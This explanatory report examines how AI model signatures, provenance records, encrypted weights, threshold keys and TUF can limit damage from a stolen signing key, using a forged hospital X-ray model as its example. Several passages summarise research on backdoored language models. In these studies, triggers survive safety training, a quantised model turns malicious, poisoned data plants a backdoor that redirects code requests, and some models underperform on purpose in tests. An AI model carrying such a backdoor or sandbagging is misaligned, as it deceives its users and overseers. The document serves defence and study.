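The 2.2-hour download is short compared with the two days that verifiers need to act on a revocation in the bridge example. The hospital can stop the forgery before it starts the download, so the download lengthens the outage but not the exposure. If the hospital kept the last genuine version on disk, it could switch back at once.

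The hospital often won't need to download the whole model. The manifest has a separate hash for each file, so the hospital can keep the files that match the genuine manifest and download the rest. If the thief altered one 20 GB file, replacing it takes under three minutes at 1 Gbit/s.

The load on the developer is heavier. Sending a terabyte to each of 5,000 verifiers, or 5,000 TB in total, would take 46 days over one 10 Gbit/s connection, but developers usually distribute models through hubs with far more capacity. A clinic with a 10 Mbit/s line would need nine days to download a terabyte, so it should receive the data on a disk instead.

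Few verifiers will therefore find the size of the weights more than a nuisance. Replacing a forged model takes much more work for a company that has adapted it, because the company has to repeat its own training and testing on the genuine one. It also has to find out that its model came from a forgery.

### Models built on a forgery

Many developers change an open model before they use it. They may fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), merge it with another model by combining the two sets of weights, or quantise it by storing its numbers less precisely to save memory. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if it was made by changing another model's weights in one of these ways, but not if it only shares the other model's design or code.

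Suppose developer C fine-tunes the forged X-ray model to read children's X-rays. Another company merges C's model with one of its own, and a third quantises the result for small computers. Each change gives the model file a new hash, and each company signs its version with its own key. When the authority revokes the key that signed the forgery, all three derived models still pass verification. A block list containing the forgery's hash doesn't match them either.

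The forgery's hidden behaviour may well have survived C's fine-tuning. In a language model, a backdoor is a behaviour that a secret trigger phrase switches on. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) cites 2024 research by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived further training, including safety training. Some of that training taught a model to hide its trigger better.

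Public records of which models were built on which others are poor. Hugging Face had nearly three million model repositories in July 2026. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that its field for a model's parent is optional and unverified. They cite a measurement that more than 60% of the models document no parent, though some presumably have none.

Researchers who need model family trees have to piece them together. *Economies of Open Intelligence* used annotators to look for parent models in model descriptions, repositories and papers. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) combines several kinds of metadata because any single field could be incomplete.

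A longer chain of derived models is more likely to have a gap in its documentation. If each of the three companies has a 40% chance of documenting the model it started from, and the chances are independent, the probability that someone can trace the quantised model back to the forgery is 0.4³, or about 6%.

### Finding the parent in the weights

The weights preserve some evidence of ancestry. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, reads 100 to 300 MB from selected positions in a 7-billion-parameter model and compares it with samples from known models, which takes about two minutes. In a test on 13 models with well-documented parents, it identified the right parent every time and reported no false matches among 107 wrong pairings. It also works on many quantised models. A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 for similarity to the original, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

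modelDNA could probably link C's model to the X-ray family, but it might not be able to tell whether C started from the genuine model or the forgery, because it reports a tie when two related candidates fit almost equally well. A thief can alter a model very slightly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a published attack on a language model that changes fewer than one weight in a million.

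Its method for taking merged models apart might do better. Let g be the weights of the genuine X-ray model, f those of the forgery and y those of the suspect model. The method finds the number β for which

y − g ≈ β(f − g)

fits best. If C started from the forgery, β should be close to 1. If C started from the genuine model, β should be close to 0, because changes from separate training runs usually point in almost unrelated directions. Bin Adil and Aamir tried a similar fit on AlphaMonarch-7B, a model with a known parent. It gave the true parent a weight of 1.000 and two decoys a weight of about zero.

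They didn't try it on a forgery, which could be harder. An investigator would need a copy of the forged model and would have to compare all the weights, since a small sample could miss the few that the thief changed. Coarse quantisation could also hide a small change. If someone distilled the forgery, training a new model on its outputs, the new model would share no weights with it, so comparing weights couldn't reveal the connection.

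### Signatures that link a model to its parents

Recording a model's parents when the model is created is more reliable. Stokes, England and Kane proposed this at Microsoft in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021), four years before OMS. In their system, developers use ordinary X.509 certificates to sign manifests for datasets, training software and models. The manifests refer to one another, forming a graph that a user can follow from a finished model back to its sources or from a source to everything built on it. Stokes and colleagues assume that the certificate authorities are secure, so they don't consider what happens to the graph when someone steals a key.

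CoSAI's second maturity level calls for the same kind of links between signatures, and CoSAI wants anyone who fine-tunes, quantises or distils a model to sign the result. For a model m with parents p₁ to pₖ, the signed record could be

R(m) = Sign(signing key, {H(m), H(R(p₁)), …, H(R(pₖ)), method})

where H is a hash function. Because each record contains the hashes of its parents' records, nobody can later swap in a different parent without breaking the signature.

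In the example, the quantised model's record leads to the merged model's, then to C's, then to the forgery's. If the hospital's software follows the links and checks every signature, it finds the revoked key three steps back and can reject the model.

This works even though the thief can write any ancestry into the forgery's own record. C believes the forgery is genuine and has no reason to hide it, so C's record names the forgery's exact hash as the parent, which lets others find the damage later.

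However, it takes only one careless party to break the chain:

| Party | What it has to do | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Sign each release and keep a list of genuine ones | Nobody can tell which ancestors to withdraw |
| Every company that adapts a model | Record all the parents and sign the result | The trail ends at its model |
| Model hub | Store the records, including those of deleted models | Verifiers can't follow the links |
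| Hospital | Check every ancestor again after a revocation | The forgery's descendants still pass |

CoSAI expects such gaps and advises organisations to verify what they can when an earlier party has recorded too little. This advice would let a hospital use more models, but it also gives a dishonest company a reason to record nothing. A hospital would be safer if it required a complete record for anything it uses on patients, though for now it would have to reject many useful models.

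Checking also takes more work. In the bridge design, the hospital consults four revocation lists for one model from another developer. The quantised model has three ancestors on the forgery's side and at least one on the other, which makes five signatures and up to 20 lists, though the paths would share some. People who adapt models also need certificates, but a bridge with five members can't admit everyone who does this on Hugging Face, so most would probably have to sign by login.

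### A draft for the whole life of a model

Sharif's draft extends the links back to the training data and forward to a model's individual answers. Sharif submitted it in March 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. Drafts lapse after six months unless renewed, and this one expired on 2 October without becoming a standard.

It defines five signed records:

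1. The training-data record contains one hash that covers every document in the collection.
2. The weight record contains the hash of the weights and of the training-data record.
3. The quantisation record links the smaller model to the original. It also lists the rounding error in each layer and the hash of the program that did the work.
4. The deployment record links the weights on a particular server to the key that will sign that server's answers.
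5. The output record covers a single answer.

An auditor starts with an answer and works back, checking each signature and confirming that each hash matches the record before it. Sharif's written procedure goes directly from the deployment record to the weight record, so an auditor of a quantised model would have to add a step for the quantisation record.

That record matters because an attacker can prepare a model that appears harmless at full precision but misbehaves once somebody quantises it. Sharif cites research from 2025 in which such attacks succeeded 88.7% of the time. The draft recommends rejecting a quantised model if its rounding errors are unusually large, but this won't catch an attacker who keeps the errors within the normal range. A stronger check would be to rerun the quantisation program on the original weights and compare the hashes, provided the program always gives the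 same result. A match would show that nobody had tampered with the quantisation, but not that the original weights were safe.

The draft has a larger gap for the derived models in the example. It mainly covers what one provider does with its own model, and it defines no record for fine-tuning by another company or for a merge, which needs links to two or more parents. Sharif also acknowledges that an attacker with the provider's root key can forge the entire chain. Name constraints from a bridge would confine those forgeries to that provider's name, so the two approaches complement each other fairly well.

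### Genuine signatures on harmful models

A developer can also unknowingly sign a harmful model. CoSAI notes that a signature doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, since these depend on the training and the data. Sharif cites a 2025 finding that about 250 poisoned documents can compromise a language model of any size. If an attacker slipped doctored images into the X-ray developer's training data, the developer might sign a model with a backdoor, and the hospital would accept it even though no one had stolen a key.

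Inspecting the weights may not fully solve this, but two studies from November 2026 had some success with it. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) compared fine-tuned models with the trusted original they came from. A script produced a one-page list of the words that the changed weights affected most. A large language model (LLM) then read this page and a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. The backdoor made generated code send its web requests to a different address.

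The LLM flagged 40 of 47 models with this backdoor and 7 of 320 clean ones. But it missed all 12 backdoors that changed a single character in the address, and all 48 in adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify a model. A simple script that read the same page did about as well as the LLM on the main test.

Bulut got better results by running the models. When given the changes fine-tuning had made to the model's output on six sample tasks, the LLM flagged 46 of the 47 models and 41 of the 48 adapters. The main experiments used a model with 270 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and no attacker tried to evade the method.

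Even a fairly accurate detector raises many false alarms when backdoors are rare. Suppose a hub screens 1,000 models, one of which has a backdoor, and the detector performs as it did on Bulut's main test. It would flag about 22 clean models and have an 85% chance of flagging the backdoored one. A flagged model would have less than a 4% chance of containing a backdoor, so the hub could use the result to choose models for closer study, but not to decide which signatures to revoke.

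Khilar recovered part of the trigger phrase from the weights, without running the model, for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test. But attackers who knew the method could defeat it, in one case without weakening the backdoor. The models were also small, and Khilar cites evidence that reading weights gets harder as models grow. One type of detector separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion it scored 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

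Khilar reviews proofs that an attacker can construct some backdoors that no efficient inspection of the weights can detect. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for certain simple networks, and Choudhary and colleagues extended it to common types of image model, which is closer to the X-ray case. The proofs assume that the attacker sets the weights directly. Khilar suggests that someone who can only poison the training data may be easier to catch. A thief with a signing key is in the stronger position because the thief can write any weights and sign them.

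*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* instead trains a second model to match the suspect model's internal activity on harmless text. The second model learns the ordinary behaviour but gets no examples of the hidden behaviour, so the remaining differences between the two models point to the hidden behaviour. The paper reports that the method works on backdoors and on models that deliberately underperform in tests, and that an attacker can't suppress the signal without giving up the hidden behaviour. This would be a considerable advance if it holds for large models, though given the proofs, the method is unlikely to detect every backdoor.

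Inspection therefore can't replace good records for a developer recovering from a theft. If the X-ray developer no longer knows whether it signed the August update, it is unlikely to find out by testing the update. If it still has the original, it can find out immediately by comparing the two files' hashes.

Separate signatures can help with safety claims. Under CoSAI's scheme, an independent laboratory can sign its own statement about a model, such as a test score. If the laboratory later finds a fault, it can withdraw that statement while the developer's signature stays valid as proof of origin. The hospital's software would have to require both signatures.

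### Keeping the weights encrypted

Revoking the developer's certificate would inconvenience its honest customers but not someone who has stolen secret weights, because the thief doesn't need a signature to use them. RAND, a US research organisation, describes such a thief as having a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them".

One answer is to encrypt the weights and release the decryption key only to approved servers. Suppose the hospital wants to run the X-ray developer's stronger, secret model on its own machines, so that patient data never leaves the building. The developer is afraid that someone at the hospital will copy the model. OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, published in September 2026, is for cases like this. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique explains how it works in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*:

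1. The developer and a custodian, which runs the service that releases keys, sign a manifest. It identifies the weights, the approved software and the hardware evidence that a server must supply.
2. The hospital's server starts the software in a protected area, which the chip isolates from everything else on the machine. The software asks the key service for a challenge, a value that is good for one use.
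3. The chip signs a statement that contains the challenge, a measurement of the running software (a kind of hash) and a temporary public key. If the manifest requires it, the graphics processor supplies evidence too.
4. The key service checks the signatures and the challenge, consults the revocation information and looks for the measurement on the approved list.
5. If everything matches, the service encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key, so that only this protected area can read it.
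6. The software decrypts the weights and runs the model. It has to renew its permission regularly. If it fails to, it must stop and erase the key.

The renewal requirement lets the developer shut down copies that are already deployed, which revoking a signature doesn't. Suppose 1,000 hospitals run the model and each has to renew every 24 hours, with the renewals spread evenly over the day. If the developer finds a dangerous fault and stops all renewals, every copy shuts down within 24 hours, and after 12 hours on average.

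This system makes the hospitals depend on the key service. If each server waits until the deadline to renew, a 12-hour failure of the service would stop about half of them. With weekly renewals, the same failure would stop only 7%, but a withdrawal might not take effect for up to seven days. A server without an internet connection couldn't use the system unless the key service ran inside the hospital's own network. Siddique told Pogorelec that the manifest "protects the model from the customer", but a hospital may not want a supplier to be able to switch off a diagnostic tool.

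The scheme also offers some protection against a stolen signing key. The key service accepts only a manifest that its operator has fixed in advance, so a thief with the developer's signing key couldn't add a server program containing spyware to the approved list just by signing a new manifest. But the thief could still publish a forged model without encryption, so the hospital's software would have to refuse unencrypted versions of the model.

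### What the demonstration proves

Siddique ran the public example, in which a server requests the key twice. The key service released the key for the approved measurement but refused when the measurement stood for modified software, because it wasn't on the list. OPAQUE's test suite also passed all 91 checks, which cover signatures, key release, renewal and the lineage of derived models.

These results show that the program's logic works as OPAQUE intended, but they reveal little about security on real machines. As Pogorelec reports, the example runs in one ordinary Python process, with made-up hardware evidence and a placeholder for the key. It loads no weights. The 91 checks use artificial root certificates and skip the cryptographic evidence from graphics processors, where a large model would run. Siddique adds that the Python code can't prove a real server erases the key from its memory.

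OPAQUE told Pogorelec that it had also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. These runs are better evidence that the parts work together, but they don't show that the parts resist an attacker with physical access, which the hospital's own staff would have. A developer would need to test the exact machines that its customers use.

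### When the plaintext escapes

This protection depends on nobody getting an unencrypted copy of the weights. The key service controls who can decrypt them, but a thief who already has the decrypted weights doesn't need the service, and renewals have no effect on a copy that runs outside the protected area. The thief can also fine-tune that copy and publish the result without recording which model it came from.

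A copy of the weights can get out in several ways. The approved software may include a function that exports them. Its measurement would still match the list, because a measurement identifies the program but doesn't show whether it is safe. An attacker may extract the secret key that the chip uses to sign its evidence, and could then produce valid statements for a protected area that doesn't exist. Pogorelec notes that a valid signature doesn't show whether the key was authorised or extracted from the hardware by an attacker, and that researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips. A thief may also take the weights from the developer's own training machines before anyone encrypts them.

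Copying a model's abilities may not require its weights. Sharif mentions a case from February 2026 in which three AI laboratories used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges to extract capabilities from a leading model. A customer with an approved server could question an encrypted model in the same way. The developer could limit the number of questions, but once a rival has trained a new model on the answers, withdrawing a key or certificate would not stop that model.

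## Other ways to limit a stolen key

A bridge with name constraints limits what a thief can forge, but the thief still needs only one key to forge something. At the hospital, a thief could forge the X-ray model with any one of the bridge's, root B's, B1's or the signer's keys. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) raises the same objection to certificate chains in general. Other designs force a thief to steal more than one key, or leave the developer with no long-lived key to steal.

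### Splitting a key among several people

In threshold signing, n people each hold a share of one signing key, and any k of them can sign together. *RFC 9591*, by Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, specifies a method called FROST.

Suppose the X-ray developer wants any three of five employees to be able to sign. If the key is s = 42, the developer could pick two random numbers, 7 and 3, and hide the key in a curve:

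f(x) = 42 + 7x + 3x²

| Employee | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share f(x) | 52 | 68 | 90 | 118 | 152 |

Three points determine a curve of this kind, so employees 1, 2 and 3 could recover the key as f(0) = 3 × 52 − 3 × 68 + 90 = 42. Two employees couldn't, because for every possible key there is a curve through both their points. (Real shares are remainders after division by a 76-digit prime. Without that step, they would leak hints about the key.)

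The employees can sign without putting the key back together. A FROST signature contains the number z = r + c × s, where r is a fresh random number, c is a hash that depends on the manifest, and s is the key. Employee 1 computes r₁ + c × 3 × 52, employee 2 computes r₂ − c × 3 × 68, and employee 3 computes r₃ + c × 90. A coordinator adds the results to get r + c × 42, where r = r₁ + r₂ + r₃. This takes two rounds of messages, because the employees first have to commit to their random numbers.

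The result can be verified as an ordinary Ed25519 signature, a common type, so the developer can split the key without any change to the hospital's software or the bridge.

If each share has an independent 1% chance of theft in a year, the chance that a thief gets three or more is about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100 for an undivided key. The developer can also lose two shares and still sign. But the thefts aren't independent if all five employees keep their shares on laptops with the same security flaw. A patient thief might also steal one share a year, so the employees should periodically refresh their shares by adding a new random curve whose value at x = 0 is zero, which changes every share but not the key.

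Splitting the key doesn't help if the employees sign whatever they receive. In FROST, the coordinator chooses the message, so an intruder who controls the coordinator's computer could send employees the manifest of an altered model to sign. Each employee should get the correct hash from another source, such as the training team's own record.

The developer also has to create the shares safely. If one computer generates the whole key and then divides it, an intruder on that computer can copy the key first. *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization* (Porechna, 2026) therefore counts a scheme as safe from a single thief only if no person or device ever holds the whole key, even during setup. By that standard, a hardware device that holds the complete key and signs after three people approve is weaker than FROST, although it is simpler to run.

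Splitting a key is harder for signatures designed to resist quantum computers. ML-DSA, which is becoming the usual choice, discards some signing attempts after a check that involves the secret key. *TALUS* (Kao, 2026) explains that earlier schemes had to run this check jointly on every attempt, which took many rounds of messages. It proposes a faster scheme whose signatures work with existing ML-DSA verifiers.

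No formal standard covers any of this yet, and FROST's specification is only informational. In January 2026 the US standards institute NIST invited proposals for splitting keys. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) requires the results to be interchangeable with those of an undivided key. By October, NIST had received 60 preview papers, including one on FROST and at least three on ML-DSA, but it hadn't confirmed a deadline for full submissions.

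A developer that splits a key with FROST today would have to replace the shares and the signing procedure when it moved to ML-DSA. Porechna found this problem in every surveyed design that produces one ordinary signature without giving anyone the whole key. The developer could instead give each employee a separate key and have the verifier count signatures. Each employee could then change algorithms independently, but the hospital would need software that can count the signatures.

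### Replacing a stolen key with an offline one

Samuel and colleagues chose separate keys for The Update Framework (TUF), which is also the source of the idea of a daily statement that revocation lists are current. They had seen intrusions at two Linux distributions in August 2008. At Fedora, an intruder reached the server that signed packages, and Fedora had to distribute its new key in a package signed with the old, possibly stolen one. At Red Hat, an intruder got the signing system to sign malicious copies of OpenSSH, a remote-login program, although Red Hat believes the key never left its hardware.

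TUF divides the work among four roles, each with its own keys:

- The root role lists the valid keys for every role. Its keys stay offline.
- The targets role lists the approved files and their hashes.
- The snapshot role records which versions of these lists belong together.
- The timestamp role frequently signs a short-lived statement that the snapshot is current. Its key has to be online.

To deliver a malicious file, a thief needs either the root keys or the targets, snapshot and timestamp keys together. The snapshot and timestamp keys are often both on online servers, so a thief who breaks into those servers needs only the targets keys as well. Samuel and colleagues therefore recommend requiring at least two signatures for the root and targets roles. They also advise generating the keys with different software, so that a fault like eMudhra's would weaken only one key.

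Suppose a thief steals one of the X-ray developer's targets keys, and the hospital has version 7 of the root file. The Update Framework's specification sets out the recovery:

1. The root keyholders sign version 8, which leaves out the stolen key and lists a new one.
2. The hospital's software downloads version 8.
3. It checks that enough of the root keys in version 7 signed the new file, and enough of those in version 8.
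4. From then on, it ignores signatures from the stolen key.

The developer can replace a stolen root key in the same way, as long as the thief has fewer root keys than the threshold. TUF is better for B's own customers than the bridge design, in which they have to replace root B by hand. A server that has been offline for a year can download each root file it missed, in order. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, uses the same double check and stops after 32 new root files in one session.

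Organisations that use TUF require different numbers of signatures. Sigstore's root has five keyholders, each with one hardware key, and by default three of them must sign. *Offline Factory TUF Keys*, a guide from the company Foundries.io, shows a targets role that needs two signatures for production software on devices. If a targets key is lost, the root key can authorise a new one. In June 2026 a repository run by Thomson Reuters (2026) had a timestamp that expired within a week and a root file that lasted about a year. This gave it TUF's protection against outdated files, but it lacked the protection of a threshold because its root and targets roles each needed only one signature.

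TUF has no equivalent of a cross-certificate. Its specification keeps repositories separate and gives outside keys no authority, so a hospital with five suppliers needs five root files. The developers could instead share one repository whose targets role authorizes B's keys only for B's files. Samuel and colleagues built a similar prototype for Python's package index, with a separate role for each of more than 8,000 libraries. Sharing a repository limits what a thief can do with one developer's key, much as a name constraint does, but whoever holds the common root keys can overrule every developer.

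### Requiring a second organisation's signature

The hospital could require two signatures on the X-ray model, one from the developer and one from an independent laboratory. Both can sign the same manifest, because OMS keeps signatures in separate files. A thief would then have to compromise both organisations, but only if the laboratory does more than verify the developer's signature, because a forgery made with the stolen key would pass that check.

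Checking where a release came from isn't enough either. On 1 June 2026, an attacker added a credential-stealing worm to more than 30 of Red Hat's packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* explains that the attacker used a maintainer's account to run a counterfeit release process. The packages had valid provenance, a signed record of where and how the software was built. A laboratory that relied on that record to decide what to sign would have signed them. In September, Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reported another compromised npm package with valid provenance.

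The laboratory should therefore ask at least two named people at the developer whether they meant to release the weights with this exact hash. It should reach them in a way that doesn't depend on the developer's signing system, such as a phone number it already has. It should also compare the weights with the training team's record, after repeating any later step such as quantisation.

A second party can check ordinary software by rebuilding it from its source. Nesbitt notes that OMS's statement format, in-toto, is part of a system that can require two independent builders to produce matching output. Retraining a large model to check it this way would usually cost too much, and the new weights probably wouldn't match exactly.

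Scanning the files takes less work. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), maintainers can approve a package waiting for release only after a malware scan has finished. A similar scan of a model could find malicious code in a loading script, but it would be much less reliable at finding a backdoor in the weights.

A second signature might delay a release by a day, which is acceptable for a model that comes out a few times a year but not for checkpoints released every few hours. If the laboratory closed, the hospital would reject every new model until its staff changed the rule requiring that laboratory's signature. The hospital could instead accept a signature from any one of three laboratories, but a thief could then target the one with the weakest security.

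### A signed list of approved models

Developers publish few models, and a published model doesn't change, so the hospital could keep a list of approved manifest hashes and refuse everything else. A list covering five developers with 50 releases each would have 250 entries and take up about 50 KB at 200 bytes per entry. Listing the nearly three million repositories on Hugging Face would take about 600 MB, so a list works better for a hospital's suppliers than for a whole hub.

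A list also avoids the problem of choosing a revocation date. After the June theft, the list would contain the March release and the August update but not the July forgery, although the same key signed all three. The developer still has to replace the stolen key, but the hospital can keep using both genuine models without new signatures.

However, someone has to sign the list, and a thief with the list's key could approve a forgery of any developer's model. The operator can reduce this risk by requiring three of five keyholders to sign each version. The hospital can reduce it further by also requiring the developer's own signature, so that a thief would need to compromise both the list and the developer. Whoever signs the list has to confirm each new entry with the developer, as the laboratory does.

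An outdated copy of the list may lack a new model, which is only inconvenient, or still include a model that the operator has withdrawn, which is dangerous. If version 42 withdraws a model, TUF's rules require software that has seen version 42 to refuse to go back to version 41. Software that hasn't seen version 42 will accept version 41 until the latest statement that version 41 is current expires, so the seven-day limit suggested for revocation lists would suit this list too.

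Each developer could publish its own list instead of sharing one with the others. A TUF targets file is essentially such a list. The hospital would then have one list per supplier, and a thief who took over one list could approve forgeries only in that supplier's name.

### Sharing one signing service

If all five developers signed through the public Sigstore service, none of them would have a long-lived signing key or a root to protect. The hospital could check all their models with one trust anchor, so it wouldn't need a bridge. But everyone would depend on the same certificate authority, Fulcio, and on the login services that Fulcio trusts.

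According to Sigstore's own security model, Fulcio might issue unauthorised certificates if an attacker compromised it or a login service. The developer would have to spot those certificates in the public log, because Fulcio doesn't monitor it.

A login system can fail even when nobody steals a password or key, as a flaw in npm shows. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, describes the affected feature, which replaces long-lived publishing tokens. A maintainer specifies which repository on GitHub, a code-hosting site, may publish a package. When that repository's release process runs, GitHub issues a signed identity token, which npm exchanges for permission to publish that lasts only minutes.

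GitHub gives every repository a permanent number as well as a name, and the token contains both. But npm checked only the name until the repository had published a package for the first time, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository after setting up the permission but before using it, anyone could register the old name and publish a new version of the package.

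The security company Bloom found more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million combined downloads a month. Its researchers carried out the whole attack on their own package. A malicious release would have had valid provenance naming the attacker's repository. Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June 2026, but GitHub, which owns npm, didn't announce its fix until 2 October. An unused permission now expires after 48 hours, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. Nobody knows whether attackers exploited the flaw.

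The mistake was in npm's rule, not in Sigstore. But a hospital could make the same mistake by accepting any model signed from a repository with a certain name. If the X-ray developer later gave up that name, a stranger might be able to register it and get a genuine Sigstore certificate. With the bridge, the stranger would have to persuade B's own authority to issue a certificate. Hospitals that rely on logins should also check the permanent number, where the certificate includes it.

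Stolen accounts are a more common danger. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes the December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a computer-vision library. The first malicious versions came from the project's own release process and had valid signed records. The attacker uploaded later versions with a stolen token, and those had no signed records. The records helped investigators tell the two batches apart but didn't stop the first batch.

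A developer can also run Sigstore's software privately. Sigstore's *Bring-your-own sTUF with TUF* explains how to set up a separate root for it. *Sigstore in an Isolated Environment* (Petrov, 2026) describes signing software images in such an environment and distributing the Sigstore settings through TUF. An attacker who breaks into the public service then can't issue certificates in the developer's name, but the developer again has to protect its own certificate authority.

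### Comparing the designs

The table shows what a thief could forge after a single theft, which for a split key means stealing one share. It assumes that people who approve a release confirm its hash with the developer, and that the TUF repositories require two signatures for the root and targets roles.

| Arrangement | B's release key | B's root key | Bridge or other shared key | B's publishing account |
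|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge with name constraints | B's models | B's models | All models except those of the verifier's own developer | B's models |
| Threshold signing, 3 of 5 | Nothing without two more shares | Nothing without two more shares | No shared key | Nothing unless three employees approve it |
| A TUF repository for each developer | Nothing without a second key | Nothing without a second key | No shared key | Nothing unless two signers approve it |
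| Second signature | Nothing unless the laboratory approves it | Nothing unless the laboratory approves it | Nothing without B's signature | Nothing unless the laboratory approves it |
| Approved-hash list and B's signature | Nothing without a list entry | Nothing without a list entry | Nothing without B's signature | Nothing without a list entry |
| Shared Sigstore service | No long-lived key | No such key | Every developer's models | B's models |

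The bridge does badly here because it and the shared service are the only arrangements in the table that a single theft can compromise. Most of the other designs can be added to the bridge, so this weakness isn't a reason to reject it. Threshold signing is the easiest to add, because the certificates look the same to verifiers. The first key to split should be the bridge's own. In the earlier example, splitting it into five shares, with three needed to sign, would cut its expected exposure from 400 pair-days a year to about 0.4, if the thefts are independent.

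A second signature also works with a bridge, which could certify the laboratory under its own name. A developer could run a private Sigstore service below its root. Its releases would then have short-lived certificates, and other developers' customers could still check them through the bridge. The members would need to test this first, because Sigstore's tools normally get their trusted keys through TUF and may not follow a path of cross-certificates.

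Some of the alternatives make a bridge unnecessary. If everyone accepts one operator, the shared Sigstore service or an approved-hash list that also contains the developers' public keys does the same job more simply. A hospital that buys from only two or three developers could install a TUF root file for each. For five developers that each release a few models a year, a list with several keyholders is probably the better choice because it stops more kinds of theft than the bridge does and doesn't depend on the hospital's software handling name constraints correctly.

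The bridge makes more sense for a larger and more varied group, such as 40 AI developers, hospital networks and government agencies, most of which have run their own authorities for years. They have already paid for secure hardware, audits and trained staff, and their computers already have their own roots installed. A federal hospital, for example, could verify a new developer's certificates through the federal root it already uses. A common list or service would require these organisations to maintain a second system alongside their own.

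Members of a common list would have different rules for protecting signing keys. A defence ministry may insist on keeping them in secure hardware, which a university laboratory may not be able to afford. The list's operator would have to set one standard for all members or record a separate judgement for each. With cross-certification, policy mapping lets the ministry's software reject the university's models while a clinic with looser rules accepts them.

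Some of these organisations may refuse to depend on a common operator, particularly one in another country. A bridge also has an operator, but one with less power than the operator of a common list. A member that loses confidence in the bridge's operator can leave by revoking one certificate, and its own customers can still check its models.
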